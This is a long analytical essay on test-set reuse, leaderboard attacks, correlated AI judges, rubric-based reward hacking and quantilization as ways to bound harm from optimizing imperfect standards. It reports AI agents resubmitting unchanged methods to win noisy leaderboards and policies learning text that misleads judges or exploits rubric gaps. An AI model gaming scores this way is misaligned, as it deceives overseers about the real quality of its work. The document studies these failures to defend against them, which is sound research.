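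In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit answers to a test whose labels are hidden and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack uses only these scores. A contestant who knows nothing about the data submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps the sets that got at least half the labels right. The contestant then submits a final set, which gives each label the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

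With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would match about 61 percent of the hidden labels, compared with about 53 percent for the best single submission. On any other labels, the combined answers would do no better than a coin flip. The extra 11 points would come from information leaked through the scores, even though nobody had trained a model on the hidden labels.

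Adaptive reuse can also mislead honest researchers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 possible predictors. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. The analyst used the held-out examples only to confirm each predictor, which sounds like good practice. The analyst kept predictors that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63 percent on both.

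### Two ways to protect a test set

Both papers propose software that stands between the developer and the test set and limits what each score reveals.

In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, when the developer asks how well a model does, a program compares the model's average score on the training set, which the developer already knows, with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, within about 4 points in the simulation, the program returns the training score, and the developer learns only that this score roughly holds up. If they are further apart, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

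The guarantee says how many holdout items *n* are enough for every answer to *m* questions to fall within a tolerance τ of the truth, except with probability β. The developer may choose each question after seeing all the earlier answers, as long as fewer than *B* of the questions involve a training score that is clearly wrong. Up to a constant factor, the number is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

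Since the number of questions, *m*, appears only inside logarithms, it can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, *n*. The budget for overfitted models can grow only a little more slowly than *n*². But the hidden constant is so large that for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires roughly 70 million items. In the simulation, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than their proof requires, and these still prevented the false 63 percent with 10,000 items.

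The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for leaderboards, is simpler. It shows a contestant a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the coding assistant's best score is 80 percent and the margin is 1 point, the Ladder still shows 80 for a version that scores 80.6, but shows 83 for one that scores 83. Most small changes therefore reveal almost nothing about the hidden items, and the displayed score can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 100 percent.

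For *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, the error in the best displayed score grows as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Situation | Error in the best score |
|---|---|
| Contestants finish all submissions before seeing a score | √(log *k* / *n*) |
| Ordinary leaderboard under the random-answer attack | at least √(*k* / *n*) |
| The Ladder, whatever the contestant does | at most ∛(log(*kn*) / *n*) |

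With 4,000 hidden items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions increases the ordinary leaderboard's error about tenfold, while the limit on the Ladder's error rises by about 10%. No leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than the one in the first row.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Across 1,785 submissions, the rankings were very close to Kaggle's and the differences were not statistically significant, so contestants would have lost little. The protection weakens if one contestant opens many accounts, since each account gets its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

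### What happened on test sets that researchers reused for years

The attack shows how bad adaptive reuse can get. Measurements of ordinary practice have been much more reassuring.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources and labeled them using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent.

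Yet the models finished in almost the same order, and the newest models lost less than older ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 3 points, while a much older method lost more than 12. If years of tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been through the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest images they had collected. For a developer, the order of the models was a better guide than any score, since scores could shift by 11 points even when researchers tried hard to repeat the procedure.

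Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set at random, shows scores on one part during the competition and decides the winner on the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, public scores were typically inflated by less than 1 percent. Most of the few exceptions had a split that wasn't really random or a tiny test set, in one case with only 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

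Tuning on a validation score isn't always harmless, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40 percent of searches for the best training settings ended with settings that did worse on new data than ones the search had found earlier.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for these mild results. Researchers who use a test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, even without software to enforce it.

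Test questions can also end up in a language model's training data, a problem called contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on original questions and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng then added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the questions of a school mathematics benchmark. When ranked on paraphrases instead of the original questions, one of these models fell 17 places and another fell 10.

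None of these public models is newer than the Llama 3 generation. The method also misses models that have memorized the paraphrases instead, although a third set of newly written questions caught them. *CoEval* (2026) shows that training a model directly on test questions can reverse a ranking. A model with half a billion parameters memorized 200 science questions and scored 100 percent on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini's 84.5 percent. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74 percent and GPT-4o mini scored 81 percent.

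This contrast supports the thought experiment's central claim. People used the same image test sets to choose among models for years without much effect on the ranking, while training directly on the questions could put a much weaker model first. But people mostly chose at a human pace and without planning to exploit the test set. An automated search can make far more attempts, and it will keep whatever raises the score.

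### An accurate score for the wrong thing

The reusable holdout and the Ladder limit one kind of error, the difference between a model's score on the test items and its score on all items from the same source. Suppose the hidden test suite contains 10,000 export jobs, and each test checks only that the job finishes without an error. With the Ladder, the developer can be confident that a policy scoring 99 percent would finish about 99 percent of similar jobs. But the policy may be using a catch-all to suppress errors, in which case the score is accurate even though rows are missing from the exports.

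New items from the same source don't help, for the same reason that fresh labels from the same raters didn't help choose between reward models A and B. Keeping the suite out of training makes the policy less likely to learn a trick that works only on that suite. But if the training tests also check only for errors, the policy will learn the catch-all from them and use it on the hidden suite, much as the policy in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment got past the evaluators' own simple tests.

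The guarantees also require the items to be independent draws from the population the developer cares about. If the hidden suite comes from last year's customers, its score is weak evidence of how well the policy will work for a new customer whose export job works differently. However, choosing among a fixed number of finished candidates limits how far selection can move the policy, so the developer can bound the resulting loss.

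### Agents that search for alignment methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) replaced the human developers with AI agents, which can reuse a standard much faster. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, and could see the others' results on a leaderboard.

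The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40 percent of one gap and 10 percent of another would score 20 percent, and a method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero. They disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

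The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from training on benchmark data. But they repeatedly used scores on the same benchmarks to improve their choice of method, which is adaptive reuse.

Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the method that led the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. They then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark for further examination, and they acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. The remaining test was Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, and the methods showed improvements on almost every failure when tested with it.

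This careful use of held-out standards makes the result fairly convincing for the ten failures. The size of the gains on the optimized benchmarks is less certain because, as Chen and colleagues note, each winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones and is therefore biased upward.

Some agents exploited this noise on purpose. Another Claude Opus 4.8 monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. A leaderboard that ignored small improvements, as the Ladder does, would make resubmitting less rewarding. The count includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more intent on reward could overfit the held-out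 data or tamper with the scoring.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the model's score on Petri audits as the target. Over about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions, and the best reached 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Petri had been an independent check in the work with small models, but here it was used to select the best solution, so confirming the 65 percent would take another standard.

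Chen and colleagues describe all of these evaluations as proxies for how a model would misbehave in actual use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked only three areas of ability, so a method may have damaged others. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, which leaves the agents without a score to improve and the researchers without a test to hold out.

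## Can several different standards correct each other?

The winning methods in the study by Chen and colleagues also did better on nearly all the tests that the agents hadn't optimized for. All of these tests have faults, but a method that only exploited a weakness in the first set of benchmarks probably wouldn't have improved the other scores.

The triangulation reply to the regress argument is that, although no single standard is authoritative, an output that games one is unlikely to game others that fail for different reasons. The catch-all passes a test that checks only for an error message, but counting the exported rows or having an engineer read the code exposes it. Either check can catch this fix even though it may be wrong about others.

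### The idea in psychology and philosophy

Psychologists needed a way to check measures against each other because nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if other methods give similar results for the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits.

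Checking discriminant validity helps detect measures that agree only because they share a method. Suppose an engineer and a judge each rate 200 fixes for correctness and for clear writing. The judge's correctness ratings correlate at 0.7 with its own clarity ratings, but only at 0.4 with the engineer's correctness ratings. The judge is probably scoring correctness largely by how well the explanation reads. A developer can detect this without knowing how good any of the fixes are.

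The philosopher William Wimsatt generalized the idea in 1981, calling a result robust if people can detect it in several independent ways. The ecologist Richard Levins had already written in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Agreement is strong evidence only if the methods are independent. Wimsatt described a series of mathematical models in biology that all implied that natural selection between groups is weak. The models shared simplifying assumptions that favored this result, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

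Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, objected in 2009 that independence is hard to define and harder to establish. To learn whether the engineer and the judge make different mistakes, a developer has to know what their mistakes are, which requires another standard. The validation regress therefore returns, but it is milder because a few hundred clear cases may be enough to compare the two.

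Stegenga also pointed out that different kinds of evidence often conflict. In one of his examples, some evidence suggested that influenza spreads by contact and some suggested that it spreads through the air. If a fix passes the tests, but the engineer rejects it and the judge gives it 4 out of 5, triangulation offers no rule for weighing the three results, so whoever sets the weights is choosing which standard to trust.

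I think the conflict is less damaging than it sounds for a developer who wants to find faults. If two standards rank a pair of fixes differently, at least one is wrong about that pair, so the developer knows where to look. If they agree, both could still be wrong, and the developer would have no disagreement to investigate.

### Counting independent standards

How much agreement is worth depends on how often the standards err together. Suppose *m* standards are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The error in their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent standards that would reduce the error just as much:

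$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Nine standards are equivalent to nine independent ones if the correlation between them, *r*, is 0, and to only one if *r* is 1. For any *r* above 0, the effective number of independent standards can't exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.39, that limit is about 2.6, however many standards are added.

The earlier best-of-1,000 example, in which value and error vary equally, shows what this means for selection. A perfect standard would yield a value of 3.24. If the developer averages several imperfect ones, the result depends on both their number and their correlation:

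| Standards averaged | Error correlation | Effective number | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

Nine correlated standards are a real improvement on one but hardly better than two independent ones. Adding 91 more of the same kind gains about 0.06.

### How correlated are the judges?

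The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong on the same pair.

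A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentence pairs, the vote was right 77.7 percent of the time and the best judge 84.2 percent. This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because a developer without correct labels doesn't know which judge is best. On the first set, picking a judge at random would have given the right answer about 67.5 percent of the time, less often than the vote did.

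Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a somewhat better result with weaker judges. They made ten judges out of five small open models by giving each model two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted labels, the average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

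| Panel | Accuracy of the average judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models had the lowest effective number and the most accurate verdicts. The effective number counts judges in units of a typical member of the same panel, so it doesn't measure how good that member is, and 1.41 excellent judges can easily be more accurate than 2.77 mediocre ones. A developer who maximized the effective number alone would choose a less accurate panel.

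The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found that better models share more errors. It covered more than 350 models, using answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and ratings by 20 models of how well résumés fit job descriptions. When two models in the first set both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In the second set, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers in both sets, but more accurate models agreed more even after accounting for company and size.

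The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem. Question writers include tempting wrong answers, so two people working independently would also pick the same one fairly often. But shared mistakes still distort judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key overrated models less accurate than that model because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

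All these studies measured errors on fixed questions and responses that nobody had optimized against the judges. The table of best-of-1,000 results assumes that the correlation is the same at every score. But a policy in training can move toward outputs that several judges get wrong together, where the correlation may be much higher. I would therefore treat 2.18 as an optimistic estimate of how much protection those nine judges would give during training.

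The correlation can mislead even when it only describes fixed data. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20 percent of the labels in one dataset, choosing pairs on which a group of judges with a shared bias already favored the response that the original label had rejected. The correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less accurate.

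### Errors that scores can't reveal

Suppose every judge gives confident prose an extra half point. They may all be making the same mistake, or confident prose may really make a response half a point better. The scores would be the same either way, so comparing the judges with each other can't show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any shared error. If judge *j* gives a response the score *q* + *eⱼ*, where *q* is its quality and *eⱼ* is the judge's error, then for any quantity *h* that depends on the response:

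$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

The scores are the same whether *h* is part of the quality or part of the errors. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, so a panel can agree closely while being badly wrong. Agreement among standards therefore can't end the validation regress by itself. A developer needs either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about what the errors look like.

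Outside evidence has its own errors. When a label is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item, which makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. This may account for some of the correlation Kohli measured, since a narrow majority of 100 people isn't always right. But Kohli's results limit how much label errors can explain, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

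Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can remove this distortion if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, which is the independence assumption again. When they used two reward models from different families as the outside measures, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models therefore tended to rank responses to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, much as Stegenga would have predicted.

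Other methods rely on assumptions about the errors. *CARE* treats judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden confounders, such as a liking for long answers or formal writing, and estimates both without any labels known to be correct. It reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. But if every judge rewards length as reliably as it rewards quality, Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that identifying which hidden factor is quality requires information beyond the scores.

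In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan use the pattern of agreement among judges as evidence about the correct label. An Ising model describes how strongly each pair of votes tends to match. Suppose the second and third judges usually agree when the correct label is 0 and usually disagree when it is 1. If the first judge votes 0 and the other two vote 1, a simple count favors 1. But the agreement between the second and third judges is evidence for 0 and may outweigh the count.

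In an extreme case, each judge alone does no better than a coin flip, but the pattern of agreement among them identifies the correct label almost perfectly once there are enough judges. On real tasks, the method raised accuracy from 82.0 to 91.2 percent for rating search results and from 69.4 to 79.2 percent for detecting toxic text, compared with a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. The gain depends on the pattern of agreement continuing to predict the correct label. Training could change that, because a policy that adapts to the judges changes which responses they see and where they go wrong.

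### Average score or lowest score

Researchers were combining reward models before large panels of judges became common. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to combine the scores that an ensemble of reward models gives the same response: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-*n*, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no sign of overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. The plain average showed overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely.

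The conditions in this experiment favored ensembles. A synthetic gold model produced the labels, and the added errors were random, so there was no systematic human mistake for the reward models to share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for errors that the reward models in an ensemble share. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final training stage. But policies still gamed the ensembles in several ways, because all the members had similar error patterns.

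The choice between the average and the lowest score matters more for some errors than for others. Suppose the developer has nine independent standards and picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, as before. With bell-curve errors, selecting by the lowest of the nine scores gives a value of about 2.9, slightly less than the 3.1 from the average. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, the average gives only about 0.3, because the largest of the 9,000 errors is typically above 100 and still adds more than ten points to a response's average after being divided by nine.

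The lowest score yields about 3.2 in that case, almost as much as a perfect standard. A response can get a high lowest score by luck only if all nine standards greatly overrate it. This protection disappears if the standards share the same error, because the lowest score then contains it too.

Afrin and Shihab tested six rules by using each to select among 32 answers that a small model wrote to each mathematics problem. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all panels of each size. The rules differed very little. Out of 120 test problems, the average of five judges selected a correct answer on 12, the lowest score on 13, *CARE* on 11 and the best single judge on 9. The small model solved only 3 percent of problems, so this test couldn't have separated the rules unless one was far better.

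A developer can turn the lowest-score rule into a requirement to pass every standard, so that a perfect test score can't make up for an unreadable fix. But this requirement also rejects good work. If each of nine standards wrongly fails 10 percent of good fixes and their mistakes are independent, only 39 percent of good fixes pass all nine. Developers who find this too wasteful will loosen the requirement, probably starting with the standard that rejects the most fixes, which could be the only one that detects a real fault.

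### The combination as a new proxy

All these rules face an objection that doesn't depend on correlated errors. Once a developer selects by a combination of nine standards, the combination is a single score, and the whole regress argument applies to it. By a theorem that Neth restates, if the developer maximizes the combined score, any feature that none of the nine standards records falls to its lowest level. Requiring a pass on each standard prevents trade-offs between recorded features but doesn't protect unrecorded ones.

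The best evidence comes from training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A rubric already combines many small standards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with a strong judge checking each criterion. Three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model.

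When these three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When they judged the answers as a whole without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The judges were the same, so the difference must come from what the rubric covered. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

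About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning. Less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It's much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be bloated or misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

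The judges without a rubric aren't a gold standard either, and they may just prefer short answers. The trained model's scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, rose until the end of training, so a developer who had held out only HealthBench for evaluation would have concluded that the model was still improving. HealthBench also puts most of its weight on what an answer includes, which may be why it agreed with the training rubric.

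### Holding some standards back

The natural response is to leave some standards out of the combination and use them only for checking, since a standard stays reliable longer when it isn't used for selection. With correlated judges, this lowers the winner's value very little. In the example with nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, selecting by five and holding back four lowers it from 2.68 to 2.64.

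The correlation that makes the four held-out judges easy to spare also makes them poor at checking the other five. The five selecting judges give the winner an average score of about 3.99, which is 1.35 above its true value. The four held-out judges give it about 3.66. They share most of the error, so their lower score reveals only about a quarter of the overrating. A single standard with errors independent of the judges' errors would, on average, reveal all of it. Developers should therefore hold back the standard that differs most from the others, even if it is noisy.

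In several experiments, researchers trained a policy against one judge and checked whether other standards still detected the fault. In a second part of their study, Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that this judge had newly credited and asked the three held-out frontier models to check them. The frontier models kept detecting the fault as it grew. During training, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions.

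With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent across both subjects and didn't rise. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but of much the same kinds, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A weaker and a stronger judge may therefore fail for the same reasons at different rates, whereas triangulation needs judges that fail for different reasons.

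Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that uses no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training, so they gave no sign of when to stop.

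Exact answers provide another independent check. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small policies trained on school mathematics problems against a single judge. The judge accepted more and more of their answers, while accuracy on 200 held-out problems stayed flat or fell. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies never exploited two of them, and an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which gaming occurred.

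Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report a case where other judges failed to catch a policy that was gaming the judge it was trained against. They trained a small judge on the verdicts and written reasoning of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against the small judge. The policy eventually scored very well with both. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, it also won around 90 percent of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it had learned to produce text that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked.

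Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the outputs themselves and found that three judges that agreed with each other were all wrong. When they trained the small judge without the reasoning of the larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the policy's high scores no longer carried over to the larger judge. The weakness therefore seems to have passed from one judge to the other through training. That doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also wrong, since it had no part in the training, although OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b.

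These experiments support using several standards to check each other when the standards work differently. Counting exact answers or having a person read the text revealed problems that more judges of the same type might have missed. The experiments also show why a developer can't assume that two judges with different names are different standards.

### Rotating standards and hiding the weights

If some standards must enter the selection rule, a developer could at least make the rule hard to predict. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analyzed this idea in a 2018 paper on pay. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. A worker who knows how much each task counts can concentrate on whichever pays best for the effort. If the worker doesn't know which task will count more, putting all the effort into one is a gamble,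 so a worker who dislikes risk will spread the effort more evenly. The drawback is that the worker bears more risk.

A policy in reinforcement learning isn't risk-averse in this way, because training normally maximizes its average reward. Suppose the tests count for either 70 or 30 percent of the score, with equal probability, and readability makes up the rest. A fix that scores 1 on the tests and 0 on readability earns 0.5 on average, the same as if both always counted for half. Over thousands of training steps, a policy therefore learns much the same thing when these scoring weights vary randomly as when they are fixed at their average. This is only approximately true for training methods that rescale rewards within each batch, so random weights could still have some effect.

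Rotating a fixed set of standards has the same weakness, since a policy trained on each in turn optimizes their average in the long run. Rotation helps more if the developer keeps adding new standards and retiring old ones.

Hidden weights should work better against a company that wants to sell its model to the developer. The company gets one chance and can lose the sale if it guesses wrong, which puts it in much the same position as the worker.

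*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a version of this idea to rubrics. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. *Rubric Dropout* also measures gaming sensibly, by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's throughout training and treating a growing gap as the warning sign. A gap that stays constant may only mean that one judge is more generous than the other.

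*RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. This is the only one of these changes that could protect a feature the rubric had left out. Random omission can vary how much the listed criteria count, but it gives no weight to an unlisted criterion at any step.

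## What can be claimed with bounded confidence?

Combining standards doesn't protect a feature that none of them records, but a developer may still be able to limit the damage. One reply to the regress argument is that a standard doesn't have to be perfect if the developer can say how wrong it may be, on which inputs, and under how much selection.

The developer of the coding assistant could replace the vague claim "This reward model captures intent" with a specific one: "On requests like last quarter's, the starting policy writes a catch-all in at most 0.1 percent of its fixes. If we draw 16 fixes per request and keep the highest-scoring one, users will get a catch-all at most 1.6 percent of the time." At 1,000 requests a day, users would get no more than 16 catch-alls a day on average. A customer can decide whether that rate is acceptable and later count the catch-alls to check the claim.

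### A limit on best-of-n

The step from 0.1 to 1.6 percent assumes nothing about the reward model. Best-of-n can only return one of the n responses it drew, so it can't return a faulty response unless at least one of them is faulty. If the starting policy produces a fault with probability *p*, then

$$\Pr(\text{the winner is faulty}) \le 1 - (1-p)^n \le np.$$

The worst case occurs when the reward model scores a catch-all above every sound fix. Heavy-tailed errors or a blind spot that every judge shares can't make it worse. But the limit this worst case sets on the fault rate becomes too loose to be useful under strong selection. With best-of-1,000 sampling, a fault with a starting rate of 0.1 percent could appear in up to 63 percent of the selected answers.

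The limit also covers faults that nobody has listed, because best-of-n makes any kind of response at most n times as common. If harm is never negative, average harm can therefore grow at most n-fold. If a starting policy has served users for a year with little trouble, its developer has some idea of how much harm best-of-2 could do at worst, even without knowing what went wrong in each case.

However, a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one kind of request. Suppose catch-alls occur only in answers to requests about date formats. These make up 1 percent of all requests, and the starting policy answers 10 percent of them with a catch-all, so the overall rate is 0.1 percent. If the reward model always prefers catch-alls, best-of-16 raises the overall rate to only 0.8 percent, but it gives a catch-all to 81 percent of the users who ask about date formats.

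The developer also has to measure *p*. A policy with a fault rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of producing 3,000 responses without a fault. A developer who checks 3,000 random responses and finds no faults can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 percent. This takes ten times the 300 reviews the senior engineer supplied. If the engineer overlooks half of all catch-alls, the same result supports a limit of only 0.2 percent, and the limit for best-of-16 doubles to 3.2 percent.

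### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building this kind of limit into an AI system's choices. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her "quantilizer" ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. If it picks from the top 10 percent, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking at random from the whole base distribution, and if it picks from the top 1 percent, at most 100 times.

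The coding assistant could draw 1,000 fixes, score them and return one of the top 100 at random. On average, one of the 1,000 is a catch-all. Even if the reward model always ranks it in the top 100, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being returned. Users therefore get a catch-all at most 1 percent of the time, compared with up to 63 percent if the assistant returns the highest-scoring fix.

Best-of-10 has the same limit and needs far fewer draws, but it selects slightly less strongly for high scores. In the earlier bell-curve example with equal amounts of value and error, choosing at random from the top tenth gives an average value of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for best-of-10. The forum post *when to use quantilization* describes Taylor's general result that no rule achieves a higher expected score than choosing from the top tenth without making some action more than 10 times as likely as before.

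None of this helps much with common faults. If 8 percent of the starting policy's fixes are catch-alls and the reward model ranks them highest, they make up 80 percent of the top tenth.

The cost guarantee also assumes that actions can be much worse than their scores suggest, but not better. Suppose one action in 1,000 has a hidden loss of 1,000 points and another has a hidden gain of 1,000, so that hidden effects average zero across the base distribution. If only the harmful action reaches the top tenth, the quantilizer loses 10 points on average, and more if the hidden effects are larger. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only imitating the base distribution exactly is safe. If hidden losses have a known limit, choosing the highest score may be better.

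MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This matters for coding agents because the limit multiplies at each step. Suppose a harmful change requires three particular steps in a row, and the starting policy takes each of them 1 percent of the time. All three then occur in one run in a million. If the developer uses best-of-16 at every step, the chance of each step could rise to about 15 percent, and all three could occur in one run in 300. Drawing 16 complete runs and keeping the best one would limit the rate to at most 16 in a million.

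### How far training may move the policy

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. A response that the starting policy produced once in a million times can become one that the new policy produces every time. To limit the fault rate, a developer has to limit how far the new policy moves from the starting one, and how well this works depends on how that distance is measured.

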